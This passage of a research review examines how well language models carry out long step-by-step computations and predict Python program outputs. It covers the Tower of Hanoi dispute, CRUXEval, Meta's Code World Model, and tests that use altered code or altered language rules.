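In a second set of tests, the model received all the words in one message and had to give the sum in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed with only four words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. The table gives results for four other reasoning models, and its last column shows the error rate that each length would imply under the constant-error formula.

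| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 steps |

These lengths would be about three times greater at the more usual 50% threshold if each step had the same, independent chance of error. They are rough estimates because cost limited the tests of frontier models to between 20 and 50 runs. Reasoning models could write at most 32,000 tokens per reply, which left GPT-5 fewer than 15 tokens for each lookup and addition. A higher limit might have raised its score.

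Numbers can be added in any order, so a model can split a list into groups and combine the subtotals. Sinha and colleagues tested a more constrained computation by asking models to multiply 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they could multiply many more with it.

These results date from 2025, and newer models can sustain long calculations, as the best of them did on Mohsenvand's thousand-digit sums. But models still do worse on longer sequences when the steps are harder. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 ran in the coding tool Claude Code, they scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

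### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Three months before the running-sum study, researchers at Apple drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar kind of failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, of which the Tower of Hanoi became the most famous. In this puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

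To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, one first moves the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, then the largest disk, and then the smaller ones back on top of it. The number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so the totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^n − 1. A program of a few lines can print the full list of moves, so a model that writes the list without tools is predicting that program's output.

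Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that their accuracy soon fell to nearly zero. Near the point of collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models do not develop a general reasoning ability that carries over to harder problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended their findings against the critics in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

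#### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a widely shared reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on output limits. Some models had stopped listing moves with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The reply also pointed out that another of the puzzles, River Crossing, had no solution at the larger sizes, yet models got zero for not solving it. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the paper was a joke and full of errors.

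Some of its points were still sound. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi tests above 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the collapse at eight disks. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves take about 2,550 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models stopped early without being cut off. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves, but in the Apple tests the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves with eight disks, and after about 100 of the 1,023 moves with ten.

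#### Slips in following a known procedure

Sinha and colleagues proposed instead that the models know the procedure, as their long runs of correct moves suggest, but eventually make a mistake while carrying it out. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if step accuracy is constant, each extra disk roughly squares the chance of an error-free solution. The table shows this for a step accuracy of 99%.

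| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The success rate appears to collapse suddenly as disks are added, even though the model is equally good at every move. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and practically none with nine disks. Nine disks take about twice as many moves as eight, so with the same accuracy per move, the success rate should fall to about 18.2% squared, or 3%. At that rate, we would expect less than one success in the 25 attempts that Shojaee and colleagues made at each size, so a constant error rate is enough to explain their result at nine disks.

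Shojaee and colleagues had two replies to the idea of random slips. First, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. That rules out unlucky sampling, but a network can make the same slip every time. Second, the models did no better when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models are bad at following logical steps. The result is just as consistent with slips, because a model that can already produce the procedure gains nothing from seeing it in the prompt. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Writing that program takes little reasoning, since it is common in textbooks and on the web, but the trials do show that the models could produce the procedure without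 being given it.

Shojaee and colleagues also found no benefit from instructions on Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. However, their instructions described a trial-and-error search, which leaves the model to find the right moves.

#### Tests that take the planning away

Later experiments gave the models a rule for every move. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would be useless. To find which disk to move, the model only had to write the move number in binary and look for the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

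They don't think the errors are independent, and they report that a constant error rate fits the data badly. In their account, small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism build up with the length of the task and cause a wrong token once they cross a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, the accuracy on a task of length c is

a = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where r measures the noise. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gives 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. So the noise formula keeps accuracy high for longer and then drops it more steeply. It fitted nearly all of their tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. A good fit is only moderate evidence for the mechanism, since the formula has two adjustable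 parameters. The collapse with the rule in hand is the stronger result.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and asked for only one move per call. Each call contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other.

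If the model is right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If a model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. A run of a million moves then has a 99.9% chance of containing no errors. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. However, an ordinary program passed the position from call to call, so the model did not have to keep track of it over the million steps.

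Some errors are systematic rather than random. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) also made one call per move and supplied the strategy, but it included Checkers Jumping. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare at every move. In Checkers Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but at a few positions OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Voting cannot fix these errors, because the wrong move wins the vote. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces on each side, none with 15, and 96% with 16, a pattern that length alone would not produce. When the system also had the model work out eight moves ahead and compared the overlapping predictions, GPT-5.2 solved all the puzzles with 15 pieces. The hard positions differed between models, which suggests that they reflect quirks of each model more than the difficulty of the puzzle.

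The Apple results contain a similar irregularity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. If the chance of error were the same at every move, the number of disks should not affect where the first error tends to fall. The models may have worked less carefully when the number of disks implied a long solution, which would fit the drop in written reasoning.

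Still, the evidence favours execution errors as the cause of the Tower of Hanoi failures. The models could state the procedure and nearly always got single moves right, and they still collapsed when they had an explicit rule to follow. River Crossing is better evidence for the Apple team's claim. In that puzzle, three actors and their three agents must cross a river in a boat for two, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. The solution takes 11 crossings, and the models typically broke a rule by about the fourth. Errors have little time to build up in four crossings, and no simple routine gives the next move, so the models had to search for one. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the larger versions of this puzzle are rare in training data.

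## Short Python functions and models trained on execution traces

An ordinary program mixes different kinds of steps, whereas a long sum or a Tower of Hanoi solution repeats the same kind many times. The program may split a string, look something up in a list, and then take one of two branches depending on what it found. To predict the output, a model has to work out what each instruction does and which one runs next.

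Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a small neural network to do this eight years before ChatGPT came out. The network had about 2.5 million parameters and read a Python program one character at a time, with no prior information about what the characters meant. One of the programs was:

```
j=8584
for x in range(8):
    j+=920
b=(1500+j)
print((b+7567))
```

The loop adds 920 to j eight times, which brings j to 15,944, and the program prints 25011. The programs could contain loops, but not nested loops. The network read each program only once, so its computation grew only in proportion to the program's length.

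When the network made a mistake, it often got the first digits and the last digit right. One program started with 1,079 and added 4,729 ten times. The correct output is 48,369, and the network trained with the paper's best method answered 48,009.

Zaremba and Sutskever reported 99% accuracy at adding nine-digit numbers, but they scored each digit separately and gave the network the correct earlier digits before it predicted the next one. If the errors were independent, the network would get all ten digits of a sum right about 90% of the time. They warned that a network can score fairly well with crude methods, such as adding each column and ignoring the carries, and said they did not know how far their own network relied on memorisation.

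### Writing out the trace

The 2014 network had to answer as soon as it had read the program. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) instead trained a transformer with 137 billion parameters to write an execution trace in what they called a scratchpad, an early form of written reasoning. At each step, the model wrote the next line of code to run and then the values of all the variables after it ran. The end of the trace contained the output.

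Nye and colleagues tested a model on 200 small artificial programs. It got 20% right when trained to answer directly and 41.5% when trained to write traces. On programs written by people, the benefit depended on the amount of training data. With about 1,100 training examples, the trace-writing model gave the right output for all three test inputs on 5% of the programs, compared with 10% for the direct model. The researchers then added traces of programming contest submissions, millions of single-line examples, and 17,000 programs that the model itself had written. With this extra training data, the trace-writing model gave the right output in 46% of runs and a fully correct trace in 42%, so when it got the answer right, it had usually worked through the program correctly. All of these runs were short, because the test included only programs whose traces fitted into 512 tokens.

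### CRUXEval

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built what has become the usual test of output prediction. They had a language model, Code Llama 34B, write 102,000 Python functions, each using one of 69 standard operations on text, lists or dictionaries. They then filtered out functions that needed difficult arithmetic, used randomness or ran for more than two seconds, and drew 800 of the rest at random. The functions have 3 to 13 lines, and a good programmer should be able to work out each answer in about a minute without taking notes. Here is one of them, with the names changed:

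```
def extend(items):
    n = len(items)
    for i in range(1 - n, 0):
        items.append(items[i])
    return items
```

The input is the list [2, 6, 1, 3, 1]. It has five items, so i takes the values −4, −3, −2 and −1. In Python, negative positions count from the end of a list, with −1 for the last item. In each round, the function copies the item at position i and adds it to the end:

| i | List before the round | Item copied |
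|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1 | 6 |
| −3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 | 3 |
| −2 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 | 6 |

The function returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], the result of looking up all four positions in the original list. The list grows by one item each round, which shifts the positions counted from the end. GPT-4 seems to have interpreted each line correctly but failed to update the program state.

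In other cases GPT-4 got an instruction wrong. The operation rstrip("a") removes every "a" from the end of a text. One function applied it to "xxxxaaee" and then applied rstrip("e"). The first operation changes nothing because the text ends in "e", so the result is "xxxxaa", but GPT-4 answered "xxxx". In another item it treated 6,173 as less than 1,000, even when it wrote out its reasoning, and rewording the condition did not help.

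GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and 81% with written reasoning. The best open model at the time got 44% right when answering directly. Even with written reasoning, GPT-4 failed on 54 of the 800 functions in all ten attempts, which means many of its errors were not random.

By 2025, an open model with 32 billion parameters was getting 94% right, which leaves little room for improvement. Published scores for the frontier models of 2026 without tools are hard to find, but they would probably be close to 100%. Li, Sun and colleagues point out in *Codoku* (2026) that a coding agent can run the function and read off the answer without understanding the program. Even a perfect score from an agent would therefore be no evidence that it can predict outputs. The functions have also been public since January 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training, which is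 one reason other researchers test models on altered programs.

### Meta's Code World Model

The model that reached 94% was Code World Model, or CWM, which Meta released in September 2025. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, argued that ordinary training teaches a model what code looks like but not enough about what it does. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions, recorded each run line by line, and added the traces to the model's training data. Take this function, called with start = 1 and n = 3:

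```
def grow(start, n):
    total = start
    for k in range(n):
        total += total * k
    return total
```

After the opening call, its trace goes as follows. To save space, the format gives a variable's value only when it has changed.

| Changed variables | Next line to run |
|---|---|
| start = 1, n = 3 | total = start |
| total = 1 | for k in range(n) |
| k = 0 | total += total * k |
| none | for k in range(n) |
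| k = 1 | total += total * k |
| total = 2 | for k in range(n) |
| k = 2 | total += total * k |
| total = 6 | for k in range(n) |
| none | return total |

The function returns 6. To predict this, CWM receives the code and the two arguments and writes the rest of the trace. In each row it predicts the new values and then the line that runs next. Most rows need only a small calculation from the previous row. The model must also predict the control flow correctly. For example, after k = 2 the loop has no values left, so the return runs after the loop header.

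The Meta team compared several ways of getting CWM to predict CRUXEval outputs:

| Method | Correct outputs | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to the return value in the trace format | 58.1% | not reported |
| Answer directly | 66.6% | not reported |
| Write the full trace | 87.7% | 497 |
| Reason in ordinary language | 94.3% | 1,164 |

CWM scored about 21 points higher with a full trace than with a direct answer. Ordinary reasoning added nearly 7 more points but was more than twice as long. The direct-answer score is less certain because the Meta team also reports 83.4% for CWM with its reasoning mode off, in a separate comparison with other models, and does not explain the difference.

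Ordinary reasoning may have come out ahead because of how Meta trained the model. Before the final stage, reinforcement learning, traces scored 87.3% and ordinary reasoning 83.3%. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct solutions to mathematics, contest and software problems that the model had reasoned about in ordinary language. The model had no similar practice at writing traces. The score for ordinary reasoning rose by 11 points, while the score for traces barely changed.

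On CRUXEval, 96.9% of the variable states and 96.5% of the next lines in CWM's predicted traces matched the real run. A state and a line together take about 23 tokens, so a 497-token trace covers roughly 20 steps. If each state had an independent 3.1% chance of being wrong, only about 53% of 20-step traces would have every state right. CWM got 88% of the outputs right, so its errors are probably concentrated in a few traces, where one wrong value makes later states wrong too.

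Traces also use many tokens. At 23 tokens per step, CWM's context window of 131,000 tokens fits about 5,700 steps, and fewer if the variables hold long lists.

### Trouble with text, and with the next line

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) reports an outside test of CWM with a slightly lower CRUXEval score, 85.0%. 73% of the wrong answers were strings (pieces of text), although strings make up only 46% of the correct outputs.

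He blames the tokenizer, which encodes "-." as a single token on its own but groups the same characters differently in the string "a-.-.b". Python can easily split the string at each "-." because it compares characters, but the model has to find the separator in a sequence that does not include the separator's token.

To check this, Rahmani nested simple operations inside one another. On data other than strings, such as numbers and lists, CWM got all 70 five-operation problems right. For strings, he selected operations that the model could do reliably one at a time, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors were independent, it should have got about 79% of the five-operation problems right, but it got only 25%. Each operation produces a stranger string than the last, and probably a less familiar sequence of tokens, so the later steps are harder than the first.

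Rahmani also tested longer runs, using programs that only shuffled the values of five variables, up to 128 times. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because CWM wrote the wrong next line, even though these programs had no loops or branches and it only had to copy the line from the code. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, CWM still had the right values after 128 steps in 90% of runs, which would correspond to one error in about 1,200 steps. The model was evidently much better at updating the variables than at tracking which line came next.

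### Does practice at prediction help with other programming?

Meta hoped that a model that can predict what code does would also be better at writing and repairing it. To test this, the team trained four smaller models, each with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. They measured output prediction on CRUXEval and, after some further training, tested how well the models could repair code on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software.

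| Special training data | Outputs predicted | Inputs predicted | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and recordings of coding agents | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Training on traces raised output prediction by 29 points but made no visible difference to repair. Training on the GitHub changes raised repair by 4 points without improving output prediction. On the reverse task of finding an input for a given output, traces added only about 6 points. So the models appear to have learned something fairly specific to following a program forwards.

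Repair might not benefit, since a repair agent can run the code and read the result, and so has less need to predict it. The agent also has to find the fault among many files and use its tools correctly, and a small model that repairs only 18% of problems may be failing at these tasks before its understanding of a single function matters. With 500 problems, the difference between 18.6% and 18.4% is a single repair, and the test could easily have missed a true gain or loss of two or three points.

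Older results also suggest that a model can be better at predicting outputs without being better at writing code, and vice versa. The scratchpad model solved 54% of a set of programming problems after its training on traces, compared with 62% for the original model. Gu and colleagues found that some models trained on GPT-written material scored over 20 points higher than Code Llama at writing short functions, yet predicted outputs no better. Among models without such training, however, those that wrote better code also tended to predict outputs better. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) concludes from Meta's experiment that researchers should measure output prediction separately from performance as an agent. That seems right, because a high score on either CRUXEval or a repair benchmark is weak evidence that a model can do the other task well.

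### Neural debuggers

A full trace includes every line, even if the user only wants one value near the end. Programmers avoid this problem with a debugger, which runs a program up to a chosen line and shows the variables there. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, trained language models to imitate a debugger without running the code. The user supplies the code, the current variables and a command, such as stepping over a function call or continuing to a certain line. The model predicts the variables at the new position and leaves out everything in between.

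The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands. It got 83.2% of CRUXEval's outputs right, while a model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch, got 57.7%. The models can also work backwards from a result to a possible earlier state, though there is often more than one. A sorted list, for example, could have started in many orders.

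Jumping ahead saves tokens, but without written intermediate values, the model has to do the skipped computation inside the forward passes that produce the new state, or find a shortcut. Even on very short functions, CWM did about 30 points worse when it jumped straight to the return value than when it wrote the full trace. The figure of more than 90% is an average over many jumps, so we can't tell from it how quickly accuracy falls as the model skips more steps.

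One command is for predicting whether the program will end normally, stop with an error or run forever. A trace cannot show that a program will run forever, because a run that has not stopped yet might still stop later. The Meta team had tested CWM on a related question with 230 small programs, half of which always terminate. To get credit for a program that can run forever, the model also had to give an input that makes it do so. CWM scored 94% with written reasoning but 37% when it answered directly, less than the 50% it would have got by always answering "terminates".

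### Errors in written reasoning about code

Most models that predict outputs today reason in ordinary language, without a fixed trace format. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia et al., 2025) examines where this reasoning goes wrong. The study tested models on 427 programs that solve exercises and contest problems, with 12 inputs for each. Some inputs were ordinary, some were extreme, such as a string of 100 spaces, and the rest were invalid, for example because an argument was missing. For invalid inputs, the model had to recognise that the program would fail. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 85% and 98%, depending on the model and the type of input.

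Abdollahi and colleagues compared the faulty reasoning with the real runs and sorted the errors into nine types:

- wrong calculations
- wrong positions in a list or string
- misunderstanding one of Python's built-in functions
- following the wrong branch or miscounting a loop
- skipping a statement
- misreading the input
- reporting a different answer from the one the reasoning had reached
- making up something that is not in the program
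- failing to check the work or follow the program's logic

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 misjudged split(), which cuts a string into pieces and has details that are easy to get wrong. For instance, if two spaces separate "a" and "b", split() returns two pieces, but split(" ") returns three because it includes the empty string between the spaces.

The constant-error formula covers errors that can happen at any step, such as a miscalculation or a skipped statement. But a model also reads the input and reports the answer once per program, and errors there can keep accuracy below 100% even on programs with only a few steps.

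Abdollahi and colleagues then gave the models help from a tool on the problems where they had miscalculated. This corrected 58% of those failures.

### Complete traces of harder programs

In CRUXEval, models predict only the final output of functions filtered to be easy. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) introduced a much harder test, TraceEval, in *CodeAlchemy*. They took real source files in 14 programming languages and had a language model rewrite each one to print a record of its own run, including events such as entering a function, taking a branch or changing an important variable. The model being tested must predict the whole record, which can be up to 300 lines long.

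Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, reproduced about 59 of the 1,050 records exactly (5.6%). It scored 30.8% on a more lenient measure, which counts how many pairs of neighbouring lines match the real record. The open model gpt-oss-20b got 1.4% exactly right at medium reasoning effort but only 1.0% at high effort, because its reasoning often used up the available space before it gave an answer.

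Exact match is a strict test for long records, since the constant-error formula gives a model with 97% accuracy per line only about a 5% chance of a perfect 100-line record. Claude's score on neighbouring lines shows that it got fewer than 97% of lines right, but it did not necessarily misunderstand most of them. Many lines include the current values of variables, so one early mistake can make dozens of later lines wrong.

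Gupta and colleagues also chose the programs for their difficulty. They began with 94,000 candidates and removed those whose records seemed impossible to predict or needed heavy computation, such as cryptographic hashes. Then they tested gpt-oss-20b, at two levels of effort, and Gemma 3 27B on the rest. They discarded programs on which every attempt scored below 5% on the lenient measure, then kept the 75 remaining programs in each language whose best score was lowest. The 5.6% therefore comes from programs on which weaker models had scored unusually low. Claude would presumably have done considerably better on a random sample of the 94,000.

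## Programs with altered code or altered language rules

A model may predict a program's output correctly because it followed the code, or because the code resembles something in its training data. Researchers try to tell which by changing the code or the rules of the language. Some changes, such as new variable names, leave the output the same, so a model that follows the program should still predict it correctly. Other changes, such as redefining the plus sign, alter what the program does, and a model that relies on familiarity will tend to give the old answer.

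### New inputs and rewritten code

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on altered versions of the CRUXEval functions. They made ten new inputs for each function by modifying the original input. They also rewrote the code without changing what it does, by swapping the two sides of a comparison, exchanging the branches of an if statement, turning for loops into while loops and inserting lines that have no effect. In a separate test, they replaced the variable names with unrelated names that are common in 50 popular Python projects.

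Here is a small function, followed by a version with new names and a swapped comparison:

```
def f(nums):
    count = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > 3:
            count += 1
    return count

def f(url):
    name = 0
    for index in url:
        if 3 < index:
            name += 1
    return name
```

Both return 2 for the list [5, 1, 4]. The table shows how many percentage points five of the models gained or lost with each kind of change. The last column gives the share of functions for which the model got every input right.

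| Model | Original accuracy | New inputs | Rewritten code | New names | Every input right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | +0.3 | −3.5 | −0.9 | 97% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | −0.2 | −9.3 | −3.3 | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | −19.5 | −22.8 | −23.5 | 56% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67–69% | −2.2 | −10.8 | −2.5 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 65–66% | −2.0 | −4.5 | −4.9 | 30% |

Most of the small open models lost only a few points. GPT-5.2 lost about 20, even though it had matched Gemini 3 Pro on the original test. The new inputs cannot be much harder in themselves, since Gemini and GPT-5 Nano did as well on them as on the old ones.

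GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original inputs also fell, from 99% to 76%, when Spiess and colleagues changed only the prompt, adding instructions to keep track of data types and possible errors. Its accuracy was therefore between 76% and 80% whether they changed the inputs, the code, the names or the prompt. We would expect this if GPT-5.2 had memorised many answers to the public test and could otherwise work out only about three-quarters of the problems. However, the new prompt also caused some errors by leading GPT-5.2 to predict crashes that did not happen.

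The comparison between models is harder to interpret because Spiess and colleagues don't report how much each model reasoned before answering. They used each model's default settings and asked for only the answer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, which could be because GPT-5.2 answered directly while the others reasoned. Written reasoning had raised GPT-4's CRUXEval score by 18 points. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and that compression made it less prone to memorising.

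Memorisation can't fully explain GPT-5.2's performance. If the model had an independent 80% chance of being right on each new input, it would get all ten right for only about 11% of functions. It did so for 56%, so it seems to handle many functions reliably and fail repeatedly on others.

Some of the new inputs made a function crash, and the model had to name the error. GPT-5.2 named it in only 15% of these cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 49%. The original prompt was a request for an output value, with no mention of errors. With an added instruction and an example of a crash, the scores rose to 81% and 98%, so the low scores were mostly due to the prompt.

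An earlier test, *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), used similar rewrites and found that models changed their predictions by up to 70%. Longer inputs can also lower accuracy, even when the code stays the same. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the best result fell from 93% on shorter inputs to 77% on longer ones.

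### Accuracy and the number of decisions

Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions a program makes in its loops. Each pass through a loop counts as one decision, plus one for every condition checked during that pass. The function above makes two decisions per number, so it makes ten for a list of five numbers. The table gives the average accuracy of all 14 models.

| Decisions during the run | Average accuracy |
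|---|---|
| 0–1 | 58.5% |
| 2–3 | 55.5% |
| 4 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 6–7 | 48.1% |
| 8–10 | 48.5% |
| 11–15 | 48.4% |
| 16–27 | 44.8% |
| 28–613 | 33.7% |

Accuracy hardly changes between 4 and 15 decisions, which a constant error rate per decision would not produce. However, the rows contain different functions (462 in the first and 75 in the last), and a function that loops many times may be simple in other ways. A cleaner test would run the same function with increasing numbers of passes.

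Gemini 3 Pro was the exception. Its correct answers tended to come from runs with more decisions than its wrong ones. But it got over 99% of the outputs right, so this finding probably rests on only about 50 wrong answers and is weak evidence that extra decisions never hurt it. The high accuracy is good evidence that runs of this length are easy for Gemini.

### Changing what the symbols mean

These tests all leave Python unchanged, but Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the language in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language that looks like C, and the prompt includes the formal rules for running it. In the swapped version of the language, addition trades meanings with subtraction, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". For instance,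 the usual rule for subtraction is that the expression v₁ − v₂ becomes v₃, where v₃ is the difference of the two values, but in the swapped version v₃ is their sum.

Take this program:

```
int n;
n = 10;
while (n > 12) {
    n = (n - 1);
};
```

Under the usual rules, 10 is not greater than 12, so the loop never runs and n stays at 10. Under the swapped rules, > means "less than" and − means "add":

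| n | Is n less than 12? | New value of n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 11 |
| 11 | yes | 12 |
| 12 | no | the loop ends |

The right answer is now 12. A model that answers 10 has used the meanings it learned in training instead of the rules in its prompt.

Another version of the language replaces the familiar symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. The rules define what each letter means, so models have no old meaning to override. Thimmaiah and colleagues first used multiple-choice questions to check that the models could read the formal notation, and most models answered nearly all of them correctly. The next table shows how often each of six models correctly predicted the final value of every variable in a program, across 162 short programs written by people.

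| Model | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |

Every model except Gemini did much worse with swapped meanings than with unfamiliar symbols. The old meanings must have interfered, because if strangeness were the only problem, the unfamiliar symbols would have been at least as hard. Scores also depend heavily on how the rules are written. QwQ 32B scored 7% when the swapped rules broke each calculation into very small steps, but 71% with a more compact notation for the same language, so the 7% evidently understates how well it can follow swapped rules.

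Larger programs were harder even for Gemini. On programs from an automatic generator, with a median of 794 lines, it scored 69% under the usual rules, 39% with swapped meanings and 47% with unfamiliar symbols. On programs that a language model had translated from C++, it scored 94%, 87% and 93% in the same three conditions. A typical run took about as many steps in both sets (190 and 180), so run length does not explain the gap. The generated programs have far more code and much deeper nesting, which probably makes it harder to find the line that runs next.

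#### The 35% score

In the benchmark's hardest task, the model must produce the whole execution trace, listing every rule the program uses, in order, with the values of the variables at each step. Accuracy is the share of programs for which the entire trace is exactly right. On the short human-written programs, only four of the 11 models scored above zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 35%.

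This score is low because the measure is strict, like exact match in TraceEval, and not because the rules were altered. Gemini got 35% both with swapped meanings and with unfamiliar symbols, and 32% under the usual rules. Typical traces have about 20 steps, so even 95% accuracy per step would make only 36% of them perfect. One wrong rule number makes the whole trace count as wrong even if all the values are correct, which helps explain why Gemini got 98% of the final values right but failed on most traces.

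### Predicting whether a program will fail

The low trace scores leave open whether models misunderstand the rules or just make mistakes in long answers. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore asked for a very short answer. The model had to say whether a program in the same small language would run successfully or stop with an error, and in the second case name the rule it broke. The researchers took 491 working programs and made five faulty copies of each:

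- one divides by zero
- one takes a remainder after division by zero
- one uses a variable that does not exist
- one has a "break" outside any loop
- one has a "continue" outside any loop

Altered language rules evidently make the task harder even when the answer is short. The tests covered only open models. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, one of the best, got 98% right on the human-written programs under the usual rules, 71% with swapped meanings and 88% with unfamiliar symbols. On the large generated programs, it got 90%, 57% and 57% respectively. Random guessing would get about 17%.

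Across all the models, the median loss was 32 points with unfamiliar symbols and 19 with swapped meanings. Thimmaiah and colleagues found the reverse, and the choice of errors is a likely reason for the difference. The swap doesn't change "break", "continue" or the remainder sign, so a model can spot most of the errors without using any changed rule. Division by zero is an exception, because under the swapped rules it looks like a multiplication, such as 3045 * 0. One program in six contains this error, so a model that missed it every time would lose about 17 points, which could account for most of the 18 to 27 points that the three best models lost. With unfamiliar symbols, the model has to look up even the word for "break".

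Some of the mistakes were trivial. For one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified the remainder after division by zero but gave rule 24 instead of rule 23, so it got no credit.

### Finding an input that changes the path

Another way to test whether a model follows a program is to ask what would have to change for it to behave differently. Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, built a benchmark called DexBench from 445 pairs of such questions. Consider this function with the input 30:

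```
def fee(age):
    if age < 18:
        return 0
    return 12
```

The model first has to identify which lines run. In this example, the function skips "return 0" and runs "return 12". The model then has to change the input, for example to an age of 10, so that the program reaches a branch it had skipped. The pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. The programs come from public collections, but a model that has memorised their outputs still has to work out these answers.

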